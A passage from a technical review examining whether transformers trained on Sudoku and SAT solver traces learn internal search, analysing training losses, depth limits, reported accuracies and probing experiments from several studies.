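The theorem is about one setting of the weights, which was not learned by gradient descent. Pan and colleagues wrote a program that translates ordinary array code into transformer weights, and the resulting network classified all 102,000 of their test formulas correctly. They say it is unclear how far transformers can learn such procedures from examples.

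Real attention always mixes in a little from positions other than the top-scoring one. The hand-built network suppresses this mixing by multiplying its attention scores by a large factor. With a factor of 17.5 or more, it made no mistakes on pairs of formulas that differ by a single token. With smaller factors its accuracy fell, and it fell further for formulas with more variables. Training would have to produce similarly sharp attention or find a method that tolerates the mixing.

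Training also sets a weaker standard than the theorem. It lowers the average penalty on random formulas, so a rule that fails on one formula in a thousand barely raises that average, while a single failure would make the theorem false. One of the two network sizes that Pan and colleagues trained has only six layers, so it can't contain their seven-layer design as written. It may run a more compact version of DPLL, or something that only resembles DPLL on the formulas it was trained on.

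In a 2023 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to solve logic puzzles in a single pass, with no written steps. The networks failed on puzzles drawn from a different distribution than the training puzzles, even when the number of propositions was the same.

### How far one pass can look

Pan and colleagues describe the power of a single pass as "fundamentally limited". Each layer runs only once, so the network's depth limits how much it can compute in a pass. Their design uses four layers to read the text and one for a round of deductions. An eight-layer network built the same way could do only a few rounds before it had to write something, and it would need to run them separately for each guess it compared.

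Some long computations have parallel shortcuts. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can track simple step-by-step machines in far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Unit propagation probably has no such shortcut. It is P-complete, so a general parallel shortcut for it would yield one for every problem that an ordinary program solves in reasonable time. Few computer scientists expect that, though nobody has proved it impossible.

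A network can also use width in place of depth when the problem is small. Each clause in Pan and colleagues' test formulas has exactly three literals, so with 10 variables there are 960 possible clauses and 1,024 possible assignments. One layer could use one hidden unit for each possible clause, and a later layer could use one for each assignment, active only if no clause in the formula rules that assignment out. Their smaller trained network has 2,048 hidden units per layer, so in principle it is wide enough to decide any 10-variable formula in one pass by checking every assignment in parallel. That would be a brute-force form of internal search. With 20 variables, the same design needs more than a million units.

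In Sudoku, the hard internal task would be telling whether a guess is a backdoor. An exact check has to follow the singles from that guess until the grid is full, and each round of singles depends on the one before. If there are more rounds than layers, a single forward pass can't finish the check. It could still follow a guess for two or three steps, which is enough to expose the dead end in row 8, or it could recognize features that backdoor cells tend to share. Writing out the steps removes this limit, because each token brings another full pass.

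### What each study wrote down

The studies differ in how much of the solver's reasoning reaches the network.

| Traces | How the solver works | What the trace contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Their own SAT solver: deduces, guesses and backtracks | Deductions, guesses, backtracks, verdict | Which clause forced each deduction |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | Singles, then a guess in a cell with the fewest candidates | Placements, guesses, dead ends | Which rule forced each placement |
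| Giannoulis and colleagues, imitation | Singles, then guesses, going back to the latest one after a dead end | Placements, guesses, dead ends | Which rule forced each placement |
| Shah and colleagues | Seven strategies, no guesses | Correct placements in the solver's order | Every elimination of a candidate |
| Giannoulis and colleagues, one guess | Singles, then one backdoor guess | Placements and the guess that worked | The failed guesses, and the test that found the good one |

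The training puzzles also differ. Shah and colleagues kept the 1.9 million puzzles from a public collection of three million that their seven strategies could finish, so their data includes no boards where the solver had to guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained on 2.7 million puzzles from the same collection and randomized the order of forced placements, which cell the solver guesses in and the order in which it tries digits. Giannoulis and colleagues generate a new puzzle for every training example. Their program picks one of the roughly 6.7 × 10²¹ complete grids at random, then deletes digits in random order, skipping any whose removal would allow a second solution.

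Pan and colleagues trained on 500,000 formulas per data set, half of them satisfiable, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. They renumbered the variables at random so that the network would see all 20 variable names in training.

### What prediction earns at a guess

None of these papers calculates what its plain next-token penalty pays for look-ahead, but the penalty formula is simple enough to work it out. Suppose the solver of Kniazev and Fijalkow is stuck, has settled on R8C8 with candidates 1 and 2, and picks one of them at random. If the network gives probability w to the 2 and 1 − w to the 1, its average penalty is

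−½ log w − ½ log(1 − w).

The average penalty is lowest at w = ½, where it equals log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Now suppose the network has worked out, by internal search or otherwise, that the 2 is correct. The solver hasn't, so half of the traces still continue with the 1. The even split therefore remains the best prediction, and knowing the correct digit doesn't lower the penalty. If the network uses that knowledge to set w to 0.9, its average penalty rises to 1.20.

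Several cells often tie for the fewest candidates, and the solver's choice among them only adds noise to the trace. In these traces one token names both the cell and the digit. If four cells have two candidates each and the solver picks evenly among the eight options, the lowest possible average penalty is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and knowing the finished grid doesn't reduce it.

Predicting the other tokens in such a trace does take skill, but only in reading the current board and keeping track of the record. In general, if each step of the solver depends only on the current board, the record so far and chance, a network that reads the board and record correctly can't predict that step any better by working out the future.

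Training can reward a transformer for starting on a difficult deduction several tokens before it has to write the result, because later positions read the activations at earlier ones. This would be look-ahead in a modest sense, since the network prepares a forced consequence without comparing options.

The other qualification is that a slight preference for the right digit barely raises the penalty. With w at 0.55, the average penalty exceeds the minimum by only 0.005 nats. A program that always takes the highest-scoring token would then choose the right digit every time. A network could guess better than chance because of what it learned at forced placements, where favoring the right digit lowers the penalty, so good guessing wouldn't prove that the training rewarded it.

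Giannoulis and colleagues get the same incentive without relying on chance. Their imitation training computes, at each step, the set S of all valid next tokens and uses the penalty

−Σ log pᵢ, summed over the tokens i in S,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to token i. This speeds up learning of the rules, because the network sees every correct next placement at once. The penalty is lowest when all tokens in S have the same probability. At a guess, S contains wrong digits as well as right ones, so the network does best by treating them alike. The authors see the drawback, and note that imitation teaches the network to go on producing wrong tokens instead of finding the right path.

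### Traces that leave out the work

In row 8, the seven-strategy solver of Shah and colleagues would instead use the naked pair to place the 2 without a guess. The training text would show only that placement, as three tokens for row, column and value. A network that tracks candidates but can't handle pairs is left with 1 and 2 as candidates for R8C8, and can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A network that carries out the elimination in its activations can bring this loss close to zero. If the solver guesses, no internal computation can remove the loss.

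The network also has to find a cell that the solver could fill before it names a digit, because it writes the row and column first. Sometimes the solver applies several eliminations in succession to fill one cell, and the network has to fit them all into the few passes between one placement and the next.

These traces reward hidden work, but that work need not be search. The penalty drops by the same amount whether the network recognizes the naked pair as a pattern or tries the 1, finds that R8C5 has no candidates left, and rejects it. If anything, the depth limit favors recognizing the pattern. The filtering also left only puzzles that some combination of the seven strategies can solve.

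### Rewarding only the guesses that work

The second method of Giannoulis and colleagues departs further from imitation. The network makes a single guess and applies the simple rules. If that doesn't finish the grid, it starts again from the same position with no memory of what it tried. Training uses only runs that contain a backdoor guess. At the guess, the penalty is

L₁ = 1 / Σ pᵢ, summed over the backdoor guesses i.

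L₁ is the average number of tries until the network hits a backdoor. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the average wait is 1/q tries. In practice, training minimizes log L₁, which is easier for a computer to handle and reaches its minimum at the same point.

Suppose a board has 10 legal guesses, of which 4 are correct digits and 2 of those are backdoors, meaning that they let the simple rules finish the grid. A network that guesses at random succeeds one time in five, so it needs 5 tries on average, while a perfect guesser needs 1. A network that has worked out the solution, but not where each digit leads, can spread its guesses over the 4 correct digits and needs 2 tries on average. To get from 2 tries to 1, it has to tell which correct digits are backdoors. That depends on what follows from each digit, and none of the imitation penalties reward learning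 it.

Good judgment saves as many tries as it does partly because the network has no memory. If the text listed failed guesses so that the network never repeated one, blind guessing would take 11/3, or about 3.7, tries instead of 5, and good judgment would save less. Giannoulis and colleagues prove that, compared with the best fixed order of guesses, dropping the memory multiplies the number of tries by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for n possible guesses, which is about 2.9 for 10 guesses.

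They compare L₁ with the sum of logarithms from their imitation method, now applied only to backdoors. The sum grows without limit as a network shifts all its probability to one of two backdoors, though that would solve the puzzle in one try. The sum also handles uncertainty badly. In an example from their proofs, a network can't tell certain boards apart. Guesses 1 to 9 are all backdoors on two thirds of these boards, and only guess 10 is a backdoor on the rest. Minimizing the sum gives guess 10 a probability of 1/19, and the network then needs about 7 tries on average. Minimizing L₁ gives guess 10 a probability of about 0.41, and the average falls to 1.9.

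The backdoor penalty moves the search for good guesses into the preparation of the training data, where a program establishes which guesses let the rules finish. The network then learns from the results without seeing the attempts. In the paper's implementation, when the network is about to guess, the program also adds 81 positions to the input, one per cell, and trains each to predict the final digit of its cell. All 81 feed into the guess within the same pass. This explicitly rewards the network for solving the board before it commits to a move, which no other trace in the table does. The extra positions give the network more room to work in parallel but no additional layers, so it still can't carry out long chains of deductions in that pass.

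A network trained with this penalty could still succeed by learning which kinds of cells usually make good guesses, without working out where any guess leads, because the reward depends only on how often the guesses work.

Across these designs, the more of the search a trace writes out, the less it rewards internal search. A trace that includes every guess and dead end rewards reading the board, one that omits eliminations rewards doing them internally, and a penalty that counts only backdoors rewards judging where a guess leads. But a larger reward for internal search doesn't make it feasible. Shah and colleagues also trained a network to fill the empty cells in a fixed order, from top left to bottom right, and it solved 7.2 percent of the puzzles. In this format, the network has to produce the first digit immediately, however many deductions that digit requires, so almost all the work has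 to happen internally.

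## Training experiments on Sudoku and SAT

Shah and colleagues trained networks of the same design (42 million weights) on the same 1.8 million puzzles, but changed the order in which the solution cells appear in the training text. The network that had to fill cells from top left to bottom right put the right digit in 58.64 percent of the empty cells, but solved 7.2 percent of its puzzles. With the cells in random order, the network solved about 1 percent of the test puzzles. With the cells in the order the seven-strategy solver had filled them, it solved 87.18 percent.

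### What the solver's order adds

All three versions of the training text contain the same puzzles and solutions. At each step, the solver's order also shows which cell can be filled using the digits so far. On most boards, only a few cells can be filled this way. A network trained on randomly ordered text must often predict a digit for a cell that nobody could fill without first working out much of the grid.

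Shah and colleagues tested whether the network trained on cells in random order had at least learned the easy cells. At each step, their solver chose the easiest cell and the network supplied the digit. The network's share of correct cells rose only from around 52 percent to 54.57 percent, so it had not learned the easy cells. They suspect that trying to learn the hard cells interfered with learning the easy ones.

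Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on Zebra puzzles, which use clues about neighbors, names and house colors to determine which person has which attributes. The puzzles had three to six people and as many attributes. The model scored 79.36 percent with a fixed order and 91.17 percent with the solver's order, a much smaller gap than in Sudoku. They attributed the fixed order's good result to the many small, easy puzzles in the test set.

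A network can also find a good order without being shown one. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained *masked diffusion models* on the same Sudoku data in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*. During training, a program hides a random set of cells and the network predicts them from the visible ones, so it trains on hard and easy cells alike and never sees an order. When the decoding program filled cells in random order, a diffusion network with 6 million weights solved 6.88 percent of the puzzles. When the program instead filled the cells where the network's most probable digit led the second most probable by the widest margin, the same network solved 89.49 percent with no further training. That was slightly more than the network seven times its size that had learned from the solver's order.

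The result depended on the rule for choosing cells. Choosing the cell with the highest single probability gave only 18.51 percent, because this rule ranks a cell where two digits have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 above a cell where one digit has 0.48 and no other digit comes close.

The network's own confidence therefore provides most of what it would have learned from the solver's order. To choose a cell, the network only has to compare how settled the cells on the current board are, without working out where a move leads. Shah and colleagues call this step search, and they claim in their title that training can elicit search. But their network could choose cells without searching in the sense that matters for inner optimizers, which is comparing possible continuations.

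### Where the trained network goes wrong

The network trained on the solver's order fills 94.23 percent of the empty cells correctly. This rises to 99.02 percent when the network is given the solver's choice of next cell, so Shah and colleagues think its weakness is finding a cell that is ready to be filled. In their examples of failure, the network makes its first mistake while a cell it could easily have filled is still empty.

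One mistake leads to others, so neither percentage directly measures how often the model first goes wrong. All of the wrong cells, 5.77 percent of the total, are in the 12.82 percent of puzzles that the model fails to solve. If those puzzles have as many empty cells as the others, about 45 percent of their cells are wrong. First mistakes are much rarer. The puzzles have at least 50 empty cells, so a success rate of 87.18 percent corresponds to a first mistake no more than about once in 360 placements.

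The errors made with hints must also be clustered. If they were independent, about four in ten puzzles would contain at least one, three times the share that fails without hints. So 99.02 percent isn't the success rate of separate deductions. The conclusion about the weak step still holds, because the hints remove more than four fifths of the wrong cells.

First mistakes tend to come early, when the network has the most empty cells to scan and the fewest digits to reason from. The network also overlooks more cells that can be filled because of their box than because of their row or column. Shah and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the text gives each cell's row and column, while the network has to work out the box. A procedure that treated all 27 groups alike would miss boxes no more often than rows, so the unevenness slightly favors the shortcut account. But a general procedure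 with a poor representation of the boxes would have the same weakness. Adding the box number to the text would help distinguish the two explanations, and Shah and colleagues leave that for later work.

Accuracy also falls with difficulty, as both accounts predict. The network solves nearly all the puzzles with the lowest ratings and around half of those rated 3 to 3.5. The rating reflects how much a separate solver had to guess, though the paper defines it in one place as the greatest depth of guesses and in another as their average number. All of these puzzles can be solved with the seven strategies, so the higher-rated ones probably need the more elaborate strategies.

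One of these is the XY-wing. Suppose a cell has candidates 1 and 2, and it shares a group with a cell that has candidates 1 and 3 and with another that has 2 and 3. Whichever digit goes in the first cell, one of the other two must be 3, so no cell that shares a group with both of them can be 3. The rule comes from trying both options for the first cell, and a solver that uses it can skip that step. A network that has learned the XY-wing as a shortcut gets the result of a small search that someone else did earlier.

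*Beam search*, run by a program outside the network, can repair many of the failures. It keeps several partial solutions at once, extends each by a token, and retains those to which the network assigns the highest total probability. Keeping three partial solutions raises accuracy from 87.18 to 91.36 percent, and keeping five raises it to 94.21 percent, which rescues more than half of the failed puzzles. The gain is larger on harder puzzles. Beam search can help only if the network assigns lower probabilities after a mistake, so that the total for the mistaken version falls below that of a correct one. The paper's headline figure of 94.21 percent therefore measures the network and the search program together.

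### Puzzles that the teacher could not solve

The seven strategies finish 1.9 million of the 3 million puzzles in the public collection, and Shah and colleagues discarded the rest. Giannoulis and colleagues list the network at 67.16 percent on the whole collection. If it solves 87.18 percent of the puzzles that suit the strategies, its success rate x on the others follows from

(19/30) × 87.18 + (11/30) × x = 67.16,

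which gives x = 32.6 percent. A network that had only ever seen puzzles its teacher could solve apparently solves a third of those its teacher couldn't.

The third figure is a real measurement, but the 67.16 percent doesn't confirm it independently. Kim and colleagues had already tested a 42-million-parameter network trained on the solver's order, which scored the same 87.18 percent on ordinary puzzles and 32.57 percent on the discarded ones. Putting 32.57 into the equation gives 67.16. Applying the same weights to their diffusion model's scores, 89.49 percent on the ordinary puzzles and 49.88 percent on the discarded ones, gives 74.97 percent, exactly the figure Giannoulis and colleagues list for that model.

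Giannoulis and colleagues are very unlikely to have run that model, since they explain a missing score elsewhere in the same table by saying that its code is unreleased. Their appendix attributes the 67.16 percent to the paper by Shah and colleagues, which does not contain that result, and adds that they "additionally computed" accuracy on all three million puzzles. They almost certainly took a weighted average of published scores. This is a legitimate way to estimate the figure, but it means that only one experiment supports the claim that the student outperformed its teacher.

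The simplest explanation for the network solving 32.57 percent of the discarded puzzles is lucky guessing. When all seven strategies fail to give a next move, the network must still output a cell and a digit, because its training text has no token for being stuck. If the cell has two candidates and the network can't distinguish them, it picks the right one half the time, and the strategies it learned may then finish the grid. If each puzzle required one such guess and the network were otherwise as reliable as usual, it would solve about 44 percent of them. With two guesses per puzzle, it would solve about 22 percent. The measured rate lies between these, so a network with no knowledge beyond the seven strategies could reach it.

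The network probably also learned some sound deductions that the solver that produced its training data doesn't use, because training reinforces any computation that leads to the right digit. Shah and colleagues say their naked triplet strategy applies when three cells of a group have exactly the same three candidates. Three cells with candidates {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} also use up three digits between them, but don't fit that description. A network that learned a rule covering both cases would solve some puzzles that a solver with the narrower rule can't, without luck or search.

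The diffusion network's 49.88 percent is a bit harder to explain by 50/50 guesses. If it made one such guess per puzzle and was otherwise as reliable as usual, it would reach about 45 percent, and some puzzles surely need more than one guess. Its choices were probably better than chance, which could again reflect wider rules.

Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the network's probabilities could. At the first placement that the seven strategies don't justify, a network that is guessing should divide its probability between candidates, while one that is deducing should be nearly certain. Retraining from a different random start would also help, because a guessing network would then solve a different third of the puzzles, while a deducing one would solve much the same ones.

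### Writing the guesses down

Giannoulis and colleagues trained a network of the same size on traces that use only the two singles but include guesses and dead ends. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other two Sudoku networks. Accuracy is the percentage of grids that are fully correct.

| Network | Puzzles that the seven strategies solve | Puzzles that they can't solve | Whole collection |
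|---|---|---|---|
| Solver order, no guesses in the text | 87.18 | 32.57 | 67.16 (average) |
| Diffusion, widest margin first | 89.49 | 49.88 | 74.97 (average) |
| Guesses and dead ends in the text | 99.5 | about 98 (calculated) | 98.9 |

The last figure in the second column comes from similar arithmetic. If the network solves 99.5 percent of the suitable puzzles and 98.9 percent of all puzzles, it must solve roughly 98 percent of the rest.

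The gap between 67.16 and 98.9 percent can't be attributed to written guesses alone, because the two networks also trained on different data. Shah and colleagues gave their network no puzzles that required guessing. They trained it for 4 million steps of 64 examples, about 140 passes over the same 1.8 million puzzles, whereas Giannoulis and colleagues trained theirs on some 96 million puzzles, once each. Changing the training data alone can make a large difference. When Giannoulis and colleagues retrained two older networks designed for Sudoku on their random puzzles, accuracy on the random test set rose from 79.3 to 92.4 percent for one and from 82.2 to 92.6 percent for the other. They didn't retrain the network of Shah and colleagues.

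Two other differences, the use of a single token per placement and a loss that counts every valid next move as correct, probably matter less. Giannoulis and colleagues compared training runs with and without them, and all versions eventually learned to apply the two simple rules with high accuracy.

The first column is better evidence that writing out the guesses helps, because a solver that knows the seven strategies can solve every puzzle in it without guessing. Shah's network has to carry out the eliminations in its activations, and it fails on one puzzle in eight. The network that writes out its guesses fails on one in two hundred. It can do without the eliminations because, where a naked pair would have settled a cell, it can try a digit and follow the consequences. The fresh training data may also account for some of the difference, but the direction agrees with the theory of what a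 single pass can do.

The 98.9 percent score is limited evidence about what the network has learned. The network scores the same on random puzzles and on the public collection, but Giannoulis and colleagues describe the two as nearly identical in distribution. It solves 99.4 percent of the puzzles in their third collection, which have 17 to 34 clues, but they regard that collection as easier. None of these collections tests the network on hard puzzles of an unfamiliar kind. The scoring also considers only the last digit the network wrote in each cell, so a grid can count as correct even if the network made invalid moves on the way.

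### How good the guesses are

Giannoulis and colleagues report 99.8 percent accuracy for the backdoor method, which uses a single guess and restarts. This is higher than the accuracy they report for the network that searches in its text. The 99.8 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the network guesses, because a network that applied the rules flawlessly and guessed at random would match it with enough restarts.

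The number of guesses measures skill. The median is 1.5 for the network trained on the expected number of tries and 2.2 for the same design trained with the sum of logarithms. For comparison, Giannoulis and colleagues calculated a median of 2.3 for an oracle that knows the full solution but not which digits are backdoors, and so places a correct digit in a random empty cell.

These are presumably medians of the expected number of tries per board, since a count of guesses would be a whole number. If so, the network gives about two thirds of its probability to backdoors on a typical board (1/1.5 ≈ 0.67). For the oracle, about 43 percent of the correct digits are backdoors.

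A network that couldn't distinguish between a cell's candidates would give at most half of its probability to correct digits, so it would need at least two tries on average. The trained network needs fewer, so even when there are no singles left to fill in, it can often identify the right candidate in the single pass that produces the guess. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a network does substantial computation within a pass without writing it out.

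The network could still be using shortcuts. The seven strategies solve nearly two thirds of the puzzles in the public collection, which resembles these random boards, so patterns such as pairs and triplets would often identify the right digit. The 81 extra positions that predict the solution help the network combine partial deductions, but they don't require it to follow one branch and then another.

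Beating the oracle is also weaker evidence of look-ahead than it seems. The oracle picks its cell at random, and many cells are poor places to guess because filling them reveals little about their neighbors. A network that could predict most of the solution and had learned to prefer two-candidate cells in crowded groups could beat it without working out the consequences of any particular guess. The case for look-ahead would be stronger if the network clearly beat an oracle that had the solution and guessed only in two-candidate cells.

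### Written search on logic formulas

Giannoulis and colleagues also applied their first method, with written guesses and dead ends, to *1-in-3 SAT*, a version of SAT in which each clause has three literals and exactly one must be true. Once a literal is true, the other two in its clause must be false, which gives the network rules to apply between guesses. On formulas with 25 variables and 15 clauses, the network found a valid assignment 99.10 percent of the time.

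These formulas are small and loosely constrained. The generator picks a random assignment and keeps only clauses that the assignment satisfies, so every formula has a solution and the network never has to prove that there is none. Most formulas have several solutions. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 3/8, so a random formula of this size has 2²⁵ × (3/8)¹⁵, or about 14, solutions on average, and starting from a chosen assignment can only raise that average. The one trace printed in the paper contains six guesses and no dead ends, and one of the guesses is for a variable that appears in none of the 15 clauses. The result shows that the method carries over to another problem, but these formulas probably require little backtracking.

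Pan and colleagues set a harder test, using formulas with 4.1 to 4.4 clauses per variable. Random formulas with far fewer clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with far more nearly always have none, so a network could score well on them just by counting clauses. Counting doesn't help near 4.26 clauses per variable. The test uses three kinds of formula. *Random* formulas have independent random clauses. *Skewed* formulas favor some variables and signs over others. *Marginal* formulas come in pairs that differ in a single literal, where one formula has a solution and the other has none.

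They also scored the verdict, SAT or UNSAT, separately from the trace. A trace is correct if every token follows the rules of DPLL, regardless of which variables the network guesses or the order of its deductions. The table gives both scores, in percent, for networks trained on marginal or skewed formulas.

| Trained on | Tested on | Verdict, 6–10 variables | Whole trace, 6–10 variables | Verdict, 11–15 variables | Whole trace, 11–15 variables |
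|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Marginal | 99.88 | 98.50 | 99.82 | 98.66 |
| Marginal | Skewed | 99.96 | 99.38 | 99.41 | 97.02 |
| Skewed | Marginal | 99.99 | 88.72 | 99.81 | 86.06 |
| Skewed | Skewed | 99.99 | 97.72 | 99.48 | 91.51 |

The verdicts remain accurate under every change of distribution, which leads Pan and colleagues to conclude that their networks have very likely learned general reasoning procedures. The whole-trace scores qualify that conclusion. A network trained on skewed formulas with 11 to 15 variables makes at least one invalid step on 14 percent of the marginal formulas, but its verdict is wrong on only 0.2 percent of them.

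So most of the faulty traces still end in the right verdict. One reason may be that a mistaken step often doesn't change the verdict. If the network writes down a value as deduced when nothing forces it, the step amounts to an unmarked guess. The verdict is still UNSAT if the formula has no solution, and if it has several, one that fits the guess may remain.

The drop in valid traces also depends on the training data. Networks trained on marginal formulas write valid traces on skewed ones at least 97 percent of the time, but networks trained on skewed formulas transfer much worse to marginal ones. If a network had learned only DPLL, it would make little difference which variables appear most often. The skewed training text seems to have taught some habits that fit skewed formulas, along with a method that works well enough on both kinds to get the verdict right. This mixture is closer to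 the in-between account than to a general procedure.

### Formulas of a new size

Pan and colleagues then tested the networks on marginal formulas with 4 to 20 variables, a wider range than the 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 in their training data. They describe the loss of accuracy above the training range as drastic. They take this as a sign that the networks haven't learned an algorithm that works for inputs of any length, and say it agrees with their theorem, in which the size of the transformer depends on the number of variables.

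Network size probably doesn't explain a failure at 20 variables. The hand-built transformer for up to 20 variables decided every test formula correctly, and listing a clause's literals takes 40 zeros and ones at this size. The smaller trained network passes 512 numbers from layer to layer for each token, so it had room for the larger formulas, but its training never required it to handle them.

Unfamiliar distances may be a bigger problem. A formula with p variables takes between 16.4p and 17.6p tokens, so a 10-variable formula takes at most 176. The hand-built network's traces take at most 139 tokens for 10 variables. If the training traces were about as long, a network trained on 6 to 10 variables never had to attend more than about 315 tokens back. A 20-variable formula takes at least 328 tokens, so its first clause would already be beyond that range when the network starts writing its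 trace.

The trained networks use *rotary position encoding*, which represents the distance between two tokens as a rotation of the numbers that attention compares. Training doesn't ensure that attention works properly at distances absent from the training data, so a network could have learned the steps of DPLL perfectly and still fail to find the clauses at those distances. The variable names are a less likely cause of failure, since all 20 occurred in training.

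Larger formulas also have more clauses, so attention has to pick out the important ones from a larger set. A 20-variable formula has at least 82, about twice as many as the largest formulas in the 6-to-10 range. Guesses can also nest more deeply, so the network may have to backtrack to a guess further back in its own text.

Pan and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the network reaches its total context limit of 850 tokens without writing SAT or UNSAT, so accuracy can fall well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The hand-built network's longest traces at 20 variables would just fit, with up to 352 tokens for the formula and about 485 for the trace. A trained network that produced a slightly longer trace would run out of space even if all its steps were valid.

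A network may therefore fail at new sizes because it never learned the algorithm, or because it learned a sound one but can't read its input. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by adding meaningless filler tokens to the training formulas, which would stretch the distances between tokens without adding variables. If the network then handled 20 variables, the position encoding caused the failure. The location of the first invalid step would also help separate them, and Pan and colleagues already check every step. A network that can't find distant clauses should make errors in its first deductions, whereas one that learned only shallow search should start well and fail when it has to backtrack from a deeper guess than any it saw in training.

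## What has been found inside Sudoku networks

Test scores are consistent with several explanations of what a trained network does, so Kniazev and Fijalkow examined the internals of their own, which completes 97.5 percent of its test grids. They trained probes to find out what information its activations contain, then altered or removed parts of the network to see which predictions depended on those parts.

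### A record of rows, columns and boxes

For each yes-or-no fact, a probe takes the 576 activations x at one position in the text and computes the probability

σ(w · x + b),

where w is a list of 576 weights, b sets the threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe like this can only weight the activations and add them up. If it succeeds, the activations hold the fact in a simple form that later layers could use directly. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others. They took the activations at the marker that closes the list of clues, where the network has processed the whole puzzle but hasn't placed a digit yet.

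Probes for the digits present in each row, column and box were perfect starting at layer 4, while probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80 percent accuracy. Probes also identified whole candidate sets correctly in layers 4 to 6.

A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if the number of the cell's three groups that contain it is 0. In the naked single example from the first section, this count is 1 for each of the eight digits already present and 0 for 7. A linear probe can compute the count and compare it with a threshold, so it can also read the candidates from a network that records which digits each group contains.

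The probes' weights suggest that the network records which digits are present in each row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the weights of candidate probes for the same digit in different cells, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). If each cell's direction were the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, all equally long and at right angles, two cells sharing one group would have a cosine of 1/3, and two cells sharing two groups would have 2/3. The measured averages at layer 6 are about 0.33 and 0.65, and cells that share no group have cosines close to 0.

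The network doesn't need a better record of which digit is in each cell. In early experiments on the same network, probes identified with perfect accuracy whether each cell was filled. Those 81 facts, together with the 243 facts about which digits are present in each row, column and box, determine the candidates for every empty cell, and the solver's rules need nothing else. The exact position of each digit matters only for undoing a guess, and the placements to undo are still in the text.

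The record appears abruptly. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on every later layer, whereas a probe trained on any of layers 4 to 7 works on the others without retraining. The record also lasts through the solving process. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in the trace, accuracy fell toward zero as the grid filled up, because they had fitted the threshold b to sparse boards. The probes still gave higher scores to digits that were present than to digits that were absent, almost without exception.

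Those later measurements are averages over boards with the same number of empty cells. So they don't show separately what happens to the record just after a dead end, when the network has to ignore placements whose tokens are still in the text.

### Candidate sets in the output scores

Shah and colleagues had earlier looked for candidate sets in their own network. Their abstract calls the method linear probing, but they trained no probe and only examined the network's output. Because their network outputs a cell before its digit, they could give it a board and any empty cell, including cells it would not have selected, and see how it scored the nine digits.

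The overlap for a cell is the share of the solver's candidates that appear among the network's k highest-scoring digits, where k is the number of candidates the solver has for that cell. If the solver's candidates for R8C8 are 1 and 2 and the network's top two digits are 1 and 7, the overlap is 50 percent. The average overlap was 93.19 percent on boards with 35 filled cells and rose to 99.37 percent on boards with 75.

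These figures are less impressive than they look. Because the experimenters supplied k, the test did not measure where the network draws the line between possible and impossible digits. They also used only puzzles that the network went on to solve, which excludes the boards where its tracking most likely failed. With 75 cells filled, most of the remaining six probably have a single candidate, so the test measures little more than whether the network identifies the right digit.

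Still, the overlap is well above what a network could reach from predicting the solution alone. A network that ranked the correct digit first and the other eight at random would average 50 percent overlap on cells with three candidates.

The more interesting cells are those where the solver's candidate set is smaller than the basic rule gives, because a naked pair or another elaborate pattern has ruled out a candidate. A network that matched the solver in these cells would be carrying out eliminations that its training text never shows. Shah and colleagues report one average for all empty cells at each stage, and a network that tracked only rows, columns and boxes could score well on most of those cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes are better evidence that networks track candidates, because the probes had to identify the whole set without being given its size. But they tested only the basic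 candidate sets.

### Whether the network uses the record

To test whether the network uses its record, Kniazev and Fijalkow made a digit seem already present in a cell's row, column and box. They took 300 boards and recorded the activations just before and just after the network filled the cell. With x₁ for the earlier activations and x₂ for the later ones, the edited version is

x₁ + Σ (w · x₂ − w · x₁) w,

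where the sum runs over the probe directions for those three groups, each scaled to length 1. The edit copies three components from the later board and leaves everything else alone.

Before the edit, the placement the network was about to make had an average logit of 16.8. A logit is a raw score that the network converts into a probability, and each additional point multiplies a token's odds against the others by about 2.7. The edit lowered this logit by about 25 points at the layer where the edit had the most effect.

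The edit changed the top prediction in 99 percent of cases, but this doesn't establish that the network uses the record to make its predictions. The same kind of edit at the earliest layer lowered the score by 14 points and changed the top prediction just as often, even though the cross-layer test indicates that the record doesn't exist yet at that layer. The early layers may use these directions in some other way, or any edit of this size may disrupt the prediction. An equally large edit along random directions, or along the directions for an unrelated digit, would distinguish between these explanations, but Kniazev and Fijalkow report neither.

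They report that the new top prediction was a legal move on the original board in 73 to 76 percent of cases at layers 3 and 4, and they take this as a sign that the edited state stays coherent. But the figure is 72 percent at the earliest layer, so this measure doesn't distinguish layers that have the record from layers that don't.

A more specific early test on this network used a board whose only naked single was an 8 in row 2. When the experimenter subtracted just the direction for "8 in row 2", the network still favored the right cell but moved its probability to other digits there. This is hard to explain as general damage, but the test used only one board.

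The attention heads provide better evidence. Many heads in the middle layers read mainly from one box, or from three neighboring rows or columns. A head that covers a column lowers the score for placing a digit anywhere in that column if the digit is already there, and raises it if the digit is missing. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three of the network's 64 heads with each head's average output over 1,280 puzzles, which removes what those heads contribute about the particular board. The table shows how the scores of illegal moves changed.

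| Region the head reads | Illegal moves in that region | Illegal moves in a similar region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

This experiment has the control that the edit lacks. Damaging a head raises the scores of illegal moves in its own region and slightly lowers them elsewhere, so the effect isn't general disruption. The effect is also small. A rise of 1.43 points makes an illegal move about four times as likely relative to moves whose scores stay the same, which matters little if its score started far below theirs. Some regions have several heads, which may explain why losing one does limited harm.

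This record of rows, columns and boxes is the most general thing anyone has found inside a Sudoku network.

### A detector for each cell

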